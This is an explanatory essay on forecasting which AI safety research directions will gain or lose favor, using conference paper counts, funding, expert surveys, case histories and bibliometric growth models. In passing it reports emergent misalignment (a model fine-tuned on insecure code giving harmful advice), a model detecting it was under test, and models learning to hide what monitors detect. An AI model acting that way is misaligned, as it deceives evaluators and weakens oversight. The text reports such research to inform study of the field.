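# Forecasting which AI safety research directions will gain or lose favor

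## What does it mean for a safety research direction to gain or lose favor?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The field has no common method. It is divided into research directions, each organized around a shared problem or method, and people and money move between them within a few years. Agent foundations, a mathematical approach that was one of the field's main approaches around 2013, now accounts for about 1% of safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences. Testing for dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing into a specialty with its own organizations and government institutes. Forecasting such shifts would help people decide which grants to award or which doctoral topic to choose.

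Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The main directions are these:

- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, to find out how it arrives at its output.
- Alignment training adjusts a model toward intended behavior, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the training.
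- Adversarial robustness is the defense of models against inputs that an attacker has designed to make them fail.
- Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful behavior before an outsider does.
- Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check themselves.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
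- AI control covers arrangements that would limit the damage even if a model were working against its operators.
- Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents and their decisions.
- Governance research deals with laws, standards and institutions.

### Four measures of favor

The favor a direction enjoys is its standing among researchers and funders. Analysts measure it by papers, people, money or stated opinion.

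Papers are the easiest to count. The usual measure is publication share, which is the number of papers on a topic divided by the number of all papers in the chosen literature from the same period.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work at each of 70 technical organizations, about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in total. The author used team pages, LinkedIn and published output, but described the final number for each organization as an intuitive guess. The analysis assigns each organization to a single category, so all 40 FTEs it counts at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are listed under interpretability and make up roughly a third of that category.

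Public grant databases record where funding goes. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* categorizes grants from Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, mostly based on their titles. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Measuring opinion about a research direction requires a survey. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 on two five-point scales. "Importance" was how strongly an expert agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. "Tractability" was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, at most 25.

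These measures can differ widely. Dangerous-capability evaluations make up about 2% of the safety papers at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026. Organizations that specialize in evaluations employ about 100 of the 600 technical FTEs, or about 17%. Evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy granted for technical safety in 2024. Six of the ten most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues centered on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The categories do not match exactly, since benchmarking is a broader term, and most of the evaluation and benchmarking grants came from one funding call. Still, relabeling is unlikely to close the gap between 2% and 68%.

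Interpretability, by contrast, has more conference papers than any other safety direction, yet *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of 323 dated events and grants, lists only about $1 million in itemized grants for it. By the compilation's calculation, interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as those grants would predict at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. The $1 million counts only publicly disclosed grants, so it excludes the $50 million that investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire and whatever AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams.

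Some of the disagreement is a matter of timing. Opinion can change within a day, while a paper requires a project, a submission and months of peer review. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, it expected projects to last 6 to 24 months, so the resulting conference papers could appear as late as 2027 or 2028. Papers therefore tend to lag, at least when a grant starts the work. Papers can also come first, because researchers with university posts or company jobs do not have to wait for a foundation. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, AI control had grants from 2021, before its papers increased sharply, whereas interpretability papers multiplied for years with little grant money.

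### Growth, results and merit

A prediction that a direction will grow is easy to check by counting papers later. A prediction that it will produce results is harder to check because it also needs a standard of success, such as a method that developers adopt or a test that catches a real fault, and people may still disagree about whether the work met that standard. A claim that a direction deserves support is even harder to check. It depends on what one more researcher or dollar would achieve there compared with elsewhere. Counting papers can't settle that, since a direction may be growing so fast that another grant adds nothing.

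People often confuse the three. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts mainly rated the merit of research areas, along with the prospect of results, but not whether the areas would grow. A reader could easily mistake the survey's ranking for a forecast. Merit and results also need separate treatment, because the experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These include several kinds of security engineering and the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

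Neither a high nor a low paper count is much evidence of a research direction's merit. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which built a database of nearly 4,000 papers, suggests that most of them were not substantive and that academic careers explained much of the volume. That is one newcomer's impression, but academics do have an incentive to publish. Counts also depend on what is classified as safety research. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, papers matching RLHF keywords rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard part of building chatbots and many people stopped regarding it as safety research. A 2021 forecast that RLHF would succeed would have been right, but whether it remained a leading safety direction depends on who is sorting the papers.

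### The conference record

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes a 2026 dataset that gives the most detailed count by direction. Machine learning publishes much of its important work at conferences, and the dataset covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of the main ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety (risks from advanced systems and misaligned goals); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The model's instructions and its reasoning for every paper are public.

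| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size, so the number of safety papers rose over a hundredfold while their share rose 25-fold. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) supports the overall trend. It used a different definition of safety, covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply well over half of those papers too, but two separately designed classifications still put the field at nearly the same size.

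Within safety, the papers are very unevenly spread:

| Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
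| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Three quarters of these papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect those two years. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

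Growth this fast makes the choice of denominator important. Suppose a set of conferences accepts 10,000 papers in year one, including 100 about safety, of which 30 are about direction A. In year two it accepts 12,000, including 400 about safety, of which 60 are about A. The number of papers about A has doubled and their share of all papers has risen from 0.3% to 0.5%, but their share of safety papers has fallen from 30% to 15%. It is defensible to say either that A is gaining favor or that it is losing favor, so a forecaster who doesn't name the denominator can claim success either way.

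Some directions have lost share while publishing more papers. In Silva's count, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Given the size of the field in those years, that is about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while its papers went from roughly 19 to more than 400. The same can happen with funding. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's donations for 2026 at more than double those of 2025, so a direction could receive far more money this year and still be falling in its funders' priorities.

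### Where the counts are weak

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as AI safety research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by keyword and found that 9.5% used vocabulary from both safety and ethics. Estimates of the field's size also vary widely. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, about 21% of the world total, which implies some 56,000 articles worldwide. The three-conference dataset has 585 for the same years. ETO searches a much larger literature, and according to its *How we define AI safety tools*, its classifier imitates human annotators who were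 applying ETO's own definition.

Category boundaries matter even more when counting papers in a single direction. The two conference counts give nearly the same size for the field, but the largest direction in 2020 was adversarial robustness in one and interpretability in the other. This is probably because Silva's scheme puts robustness work on narrow or already deployed models in a separate class. There were so few papers that classifying a handful differently is enough to change which direction ranks first.

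Small numbers make trends hard to judge. Control has nine papers in eight years. A direction that averages about four papers a year will often have three one year and six the next by chance, which doesn't show that interest has doubled. Expert surveys have the same weakness. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, was ranked on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability.

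Safety researchers publish a good deal on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in company reports and at workshops. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers none of this work, and its compilers recommend reading the dataset as a record of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. Control, for example, has nine papers in the dataset, but Open Philanthropy gave $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the organization most associated with the direction. Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023, however.

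The annual Shallow Review of technical AI safety tries to cover this wider output. *Methodology* describes how its editors compiled the 2025 edition. They gathered more than 3,000 links from forums, newsletters, conference pages and the preprint server arXiv, including all papers by about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered and pre-sorted the links, and people then went through the results by hand. The editors grouped the work into about 70 "research agendas", which they identified by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

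The review is useful for seeing the state of the field in a single year but poor for tracking change between years. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The editors attribute the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which they estimate at around 20% a year. At that rate, growth alone would have raised the 2024 count to only about 360 in 2025, so most of the increase came from the search. The categories also changed. In 2025 the editors replaced the top-level split between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" work on a model's behavior and "white-box" work on its internals. They also made evaluations a top-level section, split and merged many agendas, and described the whole scheme as specific to that year. An agenda that disappears from the list may therefore have been abandoned or moved under another heading.

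Other bodies divide the field differently. Open Philanthropy used 21 research areas in its 2025 call, and O'Brien and colleagues used 105. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the stages of engineering, with risk assessment first and then the specification, design and verification of systems. Interpretability is a category in some of these schemes and a tool that appears under several categories in others. A forecast about interpretability needs to use a single scheme chosen in advance.

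### Two yardsticks

A forecasting method should be judged by how much it improves on a simple guess, such as the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases. Suppose 20 of 100 past directions doubled their publication share within three years. Someone who knows nothing else about a new direction should then give it a 20% chance of doing so. Someone who always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time, so a high percentage of correct answers proves little when the outcome is rare.

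The base rate also helps identify questions that are too easy. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, so nearly any established direction could be expected to have more papers. But because shares of safety papers add up to 100%, one direction's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls.

The other simple guess is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest level or trend will continue. It is sometimes very accurate. Safety's share of conference papers rose by 1.9 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Another rise of that size would have brought it to 8.0% in 2026, and the actual figure was 8.3%. But the same rule would have predicted 2.1% for 2024, when the actual share was 4.2%. Individual research directions can change course just as sharply. In the keyword counts of *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability papers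 fell from about 20% of the size of the general safety literature in 2021 to 12% in 2024, then rebounded to 17% in 2025, when the trend pointed to about 9%. Persistence forecasts work well between turning points but miss the turning points themselves, which are what a funder would want to predict.

Even a simple forecast can be hard to score when the measure changes. A growth model from 2022 predicted 484 technical safety FTEs in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604, which makes the forecast about 20% too low. But the newer count includes more organizations and assumes each one has had its current number of staff every year since it was founded. These changes also raised the estimates for much earlier years, so some of the 20% error comes from the new counting method.

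## Why have AI safety directions risen and fallen so far?

In the four best-documented shifts in AI safety research, interpretability displaced adversarial robustness, agent foundations declined, sparse autoencoders rose and then partly fell out of favor, and research on emergent misalignment suddenly appeared. An informed observer could have anticipated parts of the first three a year or two ahead, but almost nothing about the fourth, mostly because the shifts had different causes.

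### Adversarial robustness

In the classic adversarial robustness problem, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice cause a classifier to mislabel it. Adversarial robustness was the leading safety direction at the main conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

An observer in 2021 had some reason to expect interpretability to do well. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), a study of publication counts, had found that interpretability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic, though its interpretability category included explainable AI, which the later conference dataset counts separately. The study also found strong growth in adversarial robustness. It therefore supported a forecast that both directions would grow, but gave little indication of when one would pass the other.

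The observer would not have foreseen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, or its effect on research into attacks. Companies then had millions of users, some of whom wrote jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language processing, found no papers on robustness or attacks in 2021 or 2022 and five to eight in each year since. Researchers mostly attacked models by altering their inputs before large language models arrived, but they now often use the model itself to help construct the attack.

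Companies also had their own reasons to pay for defenses. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* collects 2024 replies from researchers at Constellation, a research center in the San Francisco Bay Area, about the previous months. One wrote that many people at AI companies and government institutes were working on jailbreaks, partly for commercial reasons and partly to meet commitments in the companies' safety policies.

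Research on attacks and defenses grew even as the "adversarial robustness" category lost its lead. Much of the newer work appears under red-teaming and safeguards in the conference dataset. Combined with adversarial robustness, that work makes up 783 papers, against 657 for interpretability. Silva found that robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose from a combined 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Part of that rise comes from Silva's definitions, which leave out the older robustness work on narrow vision models. Still, a forecaster in 2021 would have been right to predict growth in research on attacks and defenses, but wrong to predict that the "adversarial robustness" category would keep its lead.

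### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is most associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of agency before anyone built a highly capable system. They asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. They hoped the answers would apply to any advanced AI, whatever its design. Large language models later gave newcomers something to experiment on, which the theory had never done.

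MIRI showed publicly that it was losing confidence in its research years before it turned to policy. In December 2020 it announced that a mostly unpublished research program, started in 2017 alongside agent foundations, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. By the end of that year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) described MIRI as "a policy org now". A forecaster in January 2022 could have known that MIRI had little research it believed in, but would have found the move into policy much harder to predict, because MIRI could also have taken up another technical approach or shrunk.

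Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell mainly because the rest of the field grew. That growth began before MIRI announced its change of course, which explains little of the decline. Between 2020 and 2023 alone, a direction that published the same number of papers each year would have lost about three quarters of its share of safety papers at the three main conferences. None of this is evidence about whether the mathematics is correct or the problem is worth solving.

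### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model's internal state hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network designed to separate them. It rewrites the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state at a given point, as a combination of "features" from a much larger dictionary. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct the original activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. They hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognize, such as deception.

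SAEs gained favor quickly after Anthropic published promising results in October 2023. In April 2024, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described SAEs as its current focus in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. The researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about this wider direction, along with black-box evaluations and governance research.

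In the 2024 Constellation replies, Nanda called SAEs very promising but also acknowledged the main doubt about them, that they had yet to beat simpler methods "in a fair fight on a real world task".

Early in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit its training data. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team spot misleading patterns in its data, such as formatting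 that differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough for this, but that other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used SAEs to probe a model, steer it or make it unlearn something. The probing evidence is not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of SAEs, but two of its five authors, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind study. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's results were "substantially more negative" than those its authors had posted a few months earlier. If the people running the tests were still changing their minds, an outsider could hardly have been sure of the result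 a year earlier.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would work directly on problems it considered critical to making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear score and stand in for the real goal. It would use whatever method worked, including methods that don't use a model's internals.

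Nanda gave an example in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on one about talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they could make the model stop treating theitself as under test. Nanda thought reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to this work, which had become possible only recently, with more capable models. The pivot therefore had at least two causes, a failed test and the availability of more capable models to study.

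Two years before the announcement, SAEs were a promising technique with almost no record on practical tasks. By mid-2024 an observer could have identified the test that would matter but not predicted its result. Published criticisms are a poor guide to whether a direction will lose favor. The 2024 Shallow Review linked to five critiques of SAEs and five of model evaluations, yet model evaluations remained among experts' top priorities in 2025.

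### The defense of ambitious interpretability

DeepMind asked for more researchers to take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", but did not call for an end to ambitious work. The most detailed defense of that work is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity. It compares full understanding to using a proper debugger on faulty software, and the pragmatic approach to printing out a few values and guessing. It also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current models, and that a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

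The essay's main evidence is that explanations have become simpler. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. The OpenAI team's newer circuits explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team got this result by training new models that are easier to interpret, and the essay notes that this makes the comparison harder. It also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding, which could mean that there is a lot of room for progress or that the field has made little so far.

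One commenter on the essay objected that no person could hold all the detail an AI system absorbs from the world, and that models can compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes partial explanations less reliable. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue as part of a wider portfolio. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that if developers train a model against a monitoring tool, it may learn to hide whatever the tool detects. A deeper understanding might hold up better, though it could take ten years of work and a lot of help from AI.

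Others question whether the pragmatic approach can achieve enough. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious interpretability could transform the whole problem, for instance by guaranteeing that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic interpretability may only improve existing strategies. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points to a selection effect. Research on model internals requires more resources than research that ignores them, but has to outperform it on the same metrics, so the work that continues may be whatever scores well, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better.

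Some replies address interpretability as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford lists cases in which it led to better models, going back to an image classifier from 2013. These cases show that the research can be useful, but they concern performance more than safety. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that people can build frontier systems that they understand, though Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the claim. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made the public case for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. DeepMind's team moved away from the ambitious version of interpretability the same year.

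Much of the disagreement stems from different views about how soon dangerous systems will arrive and how closely they will resemble today's. Short timelines and systems like today's favor the pragmatic side. Neither side wants to abandon interpretability, so a prediction that "interpretability" will keep its share of papers could come true even if the methods in that category change completely.

### How far papers lag behind opinion

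Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs, and three on pragmatic interpretability, one of which is DeepMind's announcement. The review came out about two weeks after the announcement, so it could include almost nothing written in response. The 44 outputs mostly reflect what people chose to work on in 2024 and early 2025, so anyone who relied on them in December 2025 would have thought that SAEs were at their most popular.

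The gap of 44 to 3 overstates the difference. Pragmatic interpretability was a new label, and similar work appears elsewhere in the review, including 11 outputs on detecting lies and deception, several of which use linear probes. The 44 also include criticisms of SAEs, such as the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Because critical papers are counted too, the number of papers on a method is a fair measure of attention to it but a misleading measure of confidence in it.

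The gap in staff numbers is much smaller. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on sparse coding in 2025 and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. Its estimate for sparse coding a year earlier was 10 to 50, so the estimate rose in the same year that DeepMind's team pulled back. These are very rough guesses. Over the same period, the estimate for researchers who adjust models through ordinary training fell from over 1,000 to over 500, and it is unlikely that half of them left.

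Opinion may also shift without many conference papers following. The Shallow Review noted a turn toward AI control in 2023 and again in 2024, and one of the Constellation replies was "Control is on the rise." The 2025 review lists 22 outputs on control, more than twice the number of control papers the three main conferences have accepted in eight years. A forecaster who trusted expert opinion would have correctly predicted the growth in control work but wrongly expected it to appear at the conferences.

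### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

By December, Arb Research had listed emergent misalignment as a research agenda of its own, with 17 outputs, 10 to 50 full-time equivalents and more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving. Some of the 17 are only loosely related, but 11 have the phrase "emergent misalignment" in their titles. The direction probably grew so fast because even a small group can fine-tune an existing model on a new set of bad examples and test the result. Researchers with other specialties could also contribute. A team at OpenAI, for instance,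 looked inside the model for features that controlled the effect.

Nobody in early 2023 could have named this direction. Even in December 2024, the closest thing in the Shallow Review was a heading for odd behaviors of current models, which the editors described as "Not an agenda, an input". An observer could have guessed that one of these oddities would start a new line of research. To estimate the probability, they would have needed a list of all the recent surprising findings, including the many that nobody followed up.

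### Slow and sudden causes

Some causes of these changes build up over years, including training programs, shared tools and the number of papers already published on a method. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, led more safety papers than any other organization in the three-conference dataset. The topics its mentors offer this year will affect what its fellows publish next year. DeepMind has released a large set of trained SAEs for its open Gemma models, so a student can write a paper on SAEs without paying to train any. And as papers on a method accumulate, each new one has more results to cite and compare against.

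These slow causes leave public traces, such as lists of mentors, software releases and citation records, which mostly predict that a direction will continue. The causes also help explain why the topics of published papers change so slowly after leading organizations change their priorities. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the dataset's compilers could check, only 150 had a known link to a safety organization or funder. Most of the authors work elsewhere and may have no reason to change topic when DeepMind does.

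Sudden causes differ in how much warning they give:

- A new kind of model gives some. AI companies often talk about what they are building, but the effect on research is hard to foresee. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, reasoning models and coding agents went from niche to ubiquitous in less than 12 months. That is shorter than many research projects.
- A surprising result gives almost none, as emergent misalignment shows.
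- A failed test often gives useful warning, because people usually know that a method has not yet passed. In 2024 an observer could have written a conditional forecast, in which SAEs lost favor if they failed to beat simple methods on practical tasks, and put a probability on each outcome.
- A leader's change of mind may also show early. MIRI admitted the failure of one research program three years before it put policy first, and DeepMind's team reported its disappointment with SAEs months before it announced the wider pivot. But leaders can point in opposite directions, as Nanda and Amodei did in 2025.

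### The persistence forecast and the problem of hindsight

The persistence forecast does badly on these cases. The horizons vary because the records cover different lengths of time. The last row adds a reversal from 2026, when the number of explainability papers at the TrustNLP workshop jumped after years of decline.

| Forecast date | Persistence forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adversarial robustness is still the largest subdomain in 2023 | Interpretability overtook it |
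| 2020 | Agent foundations has about six papers in 2025 | About eight |
| 2020 | Agent foundations has 17.6% of safety papers in 2025 | 0.6% |
| January 2022 | MIRI still puts research first in 2024 | It put policy and communication first |
| April 2024 | SAEs are still the DeepMind team's main focus at the end of 2025 | The team gave them a lower priority |
| End of 2024 | Emergent misalignment has no papers in 2025 | At least 11 outputs |
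| 2025 | TrustNLP has two papers on explainability in 2026 | 13 |

Only one of the seven forecasts came close. That is very weak evidence about persistence forecasts in general, because these directions are well known for having changed, and persistence forecasts predict no change. The explainability figures are also small enough that one unusually large workshop could account for much of the jump.

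Hindsight also affects which warning signs people pick out. Nanda's caveat about SAEs looks prophetic because SAEs later failed the test. If they had passed, people would now point to the words "very promising" in the same message as the early sign of success.

A fairer test starts from a list written before the outcome was known. The Constellation replies name several directions that seemed to be rising in 2024. Measured by conference papers, research on jailbreaks did very well, while dangerous-capability evaluations, control and model organisms all stayed small. As a forecast, the list would have had mixed results, though the researchers who replied were describing the present and did not claim to be forecasting.

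Predicting no change also looks much more accurate for steady topics, which rarely get a case history. In Silva's data on AI ethics, a neighboring field, fairness stayed near 40% of papers and privacy near 22% from 2020 to 2025. At TrustNLP, fairness and bias was the steadiest topic, with two to seven papers in every edition.

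## Can publication and citation records predict which topics will grow?

A fair test of how predictable research is must apply a single forecasting rule to thousands of topics, including steady ones. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, makes such a test possible. Researchers have tried to predict growth this way since the 1960s, using logistic curves, epidemic models and chaos theory, but Small (2006) wrote in *Predicting growth areas* that earlier studies had not given a definitive answer.

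*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) compared over a million forecasts with what happened. Its method is good at identifying established topics that will keep growing, especially in computing. CSET later applied the method to AI, with much weaker results. Neither version helps much in predicting which topics will decline.

### From papers to research communities

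The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described science as many small communities of perhaps a hundred people, each formed around a shared problem. Because a researcher can belong to several communities at once, Klavans and colleagues grouped papers instead of people. They used an algorithm to find groups of papers that cite each other unusually often among tens of millions in Scopus, a commercial database, and treated each group as a research community.

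They made two maps of science this way. The first, from 2013, groups papers published between 1996 and 2012 into 91,726 communities. They added each later paper to the community it cited most often, without redrawing the map. The second, from 2019, groups about 43 million papers into 104,677 communities.

The next step was to define growth. For each community, they found the peak year, when its share of all publications was highest up to the time of the forecast. They then compared that share with the share in the target year, three years after the forecast:

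annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

A topic's growth counts as exceptional if its share of the world's publications grows by more than 8% a year. The threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, which traditionally uses 10% revenue growth to pick out promising markets. The world's publications grow by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share means roughly 10% growth in papers.

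For its growth to count as exceptional, a community at its peak when the forecast is made has to raise its share by 26% in three years. One that peaked earlier must first regain the share it has lost. One community peaked in 2012 and then dipped. Its share rose by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017, but only 6.3% a year measured from the 2012 peak, so its growth did not count as exceptional.

### Four indicators and one score

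Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four:

- Stage measures how recently the community peaked. It is 1 if the peak is in the forecast year, 1/2 if it was a year earlier, 1/3 if it was two years earlier, and so on.
- Paper vitality measures how young the community's papers are. Each paper from the past ten years counts as 1 ÷ (age + 1), and the indicator is the average. It would be 1 if every paper came out in the forecast year and 1/11 if they were all ten years old.
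- Change in reference vitality can pick up an older community that has made a new discovery. Reference vitality is a similar average for the papers that the community cites. The indicator compares this year's value with the community's own average over ten years.
- Papers in top journals is the number of articles the community published that year in the 250 journals with the highest CiteScore, a measure based on citations.

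These indicators have different units, so the researchers standardized them by subtracting the average for all communities that year from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized value of 2 means two standard deviations above that year's average.

To set the weights, they used probit regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on several variables. They added one indicator at a time until another made little difference. The size of a community turned out to add almost nothing once the other indicators were included. The result was this formula:

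score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × papers in top journals

The computing community with the highest score in 2014 was software-defined networks, in which central software controls how traffic moves through a network.

| Indicator | Standardized value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 3.47 | 0.292 | 1.013 |
| Paper vitality | 5.03 | 0.473 | 2.379 |
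| Change in reference vitality | 0.54 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| Papers in top journals | 3.12 | 0.113 | 0.353 |
| Score | | | 3.80 |

Nearly two thirds of the score came from the youth of the papers. The community's share then grew by 45.9% a year.

The score ranks communities by their chance of exceptional growth, not by how fast they will grow. The internet of things (everyday devices that connect to a network) ranked tenth in computing that year, with a score of 3.21, but then grew by 54.8% a year, faster than any of the nine communities above it.

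### A benchmark from weather forecasting

The benchmark for these forecasts came from FUSE (Foresight Using Scientific Exposition), a program that ran from 2011 to 2017. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it to give analysts two to five years' warning of emerging technologies. According to Klavans and colleagues, one of whom was FUSE's founding manager, the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. For example, small counts distorted growth rates, and information from the future leaked into the data used to train the models.

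The program eventually borrowed a standard from three-day forecasts of major storms. The precision of these forecasts, or the share of warnings that come true, is about a third. Their recall, or the share of actual storms that forecasters predicted, is about half.

The critical success index combines precision and recall by dividing the number of correct positive forecasts by the sum of correct positives, false alarms and misses. Suppose there are 100 storms. With 50% recall, forecasters predict 50 of them and miss 50. With 33% precision, those 50 correct warnings are a third of all warnings, so there are also 100 false alarms. The index is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Correct forecasts of no storm don't count, so a forecaster who always answers "no" scores zero.

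### How well the method worked

On the first map, computing had 3,261 communities with at least 20 papers in 2014. Of these, 172 (5.3%) grew exceptionally over the next three years. The forecasts had a precision of 42.9% and a recall of 64.5%, which gives a critical success index of about 35%. A community the method picked was about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as the average community in the field. Eight of the top ten picks were correct. The other two fell well short, with growth of 4.4% and −1.0% a year.

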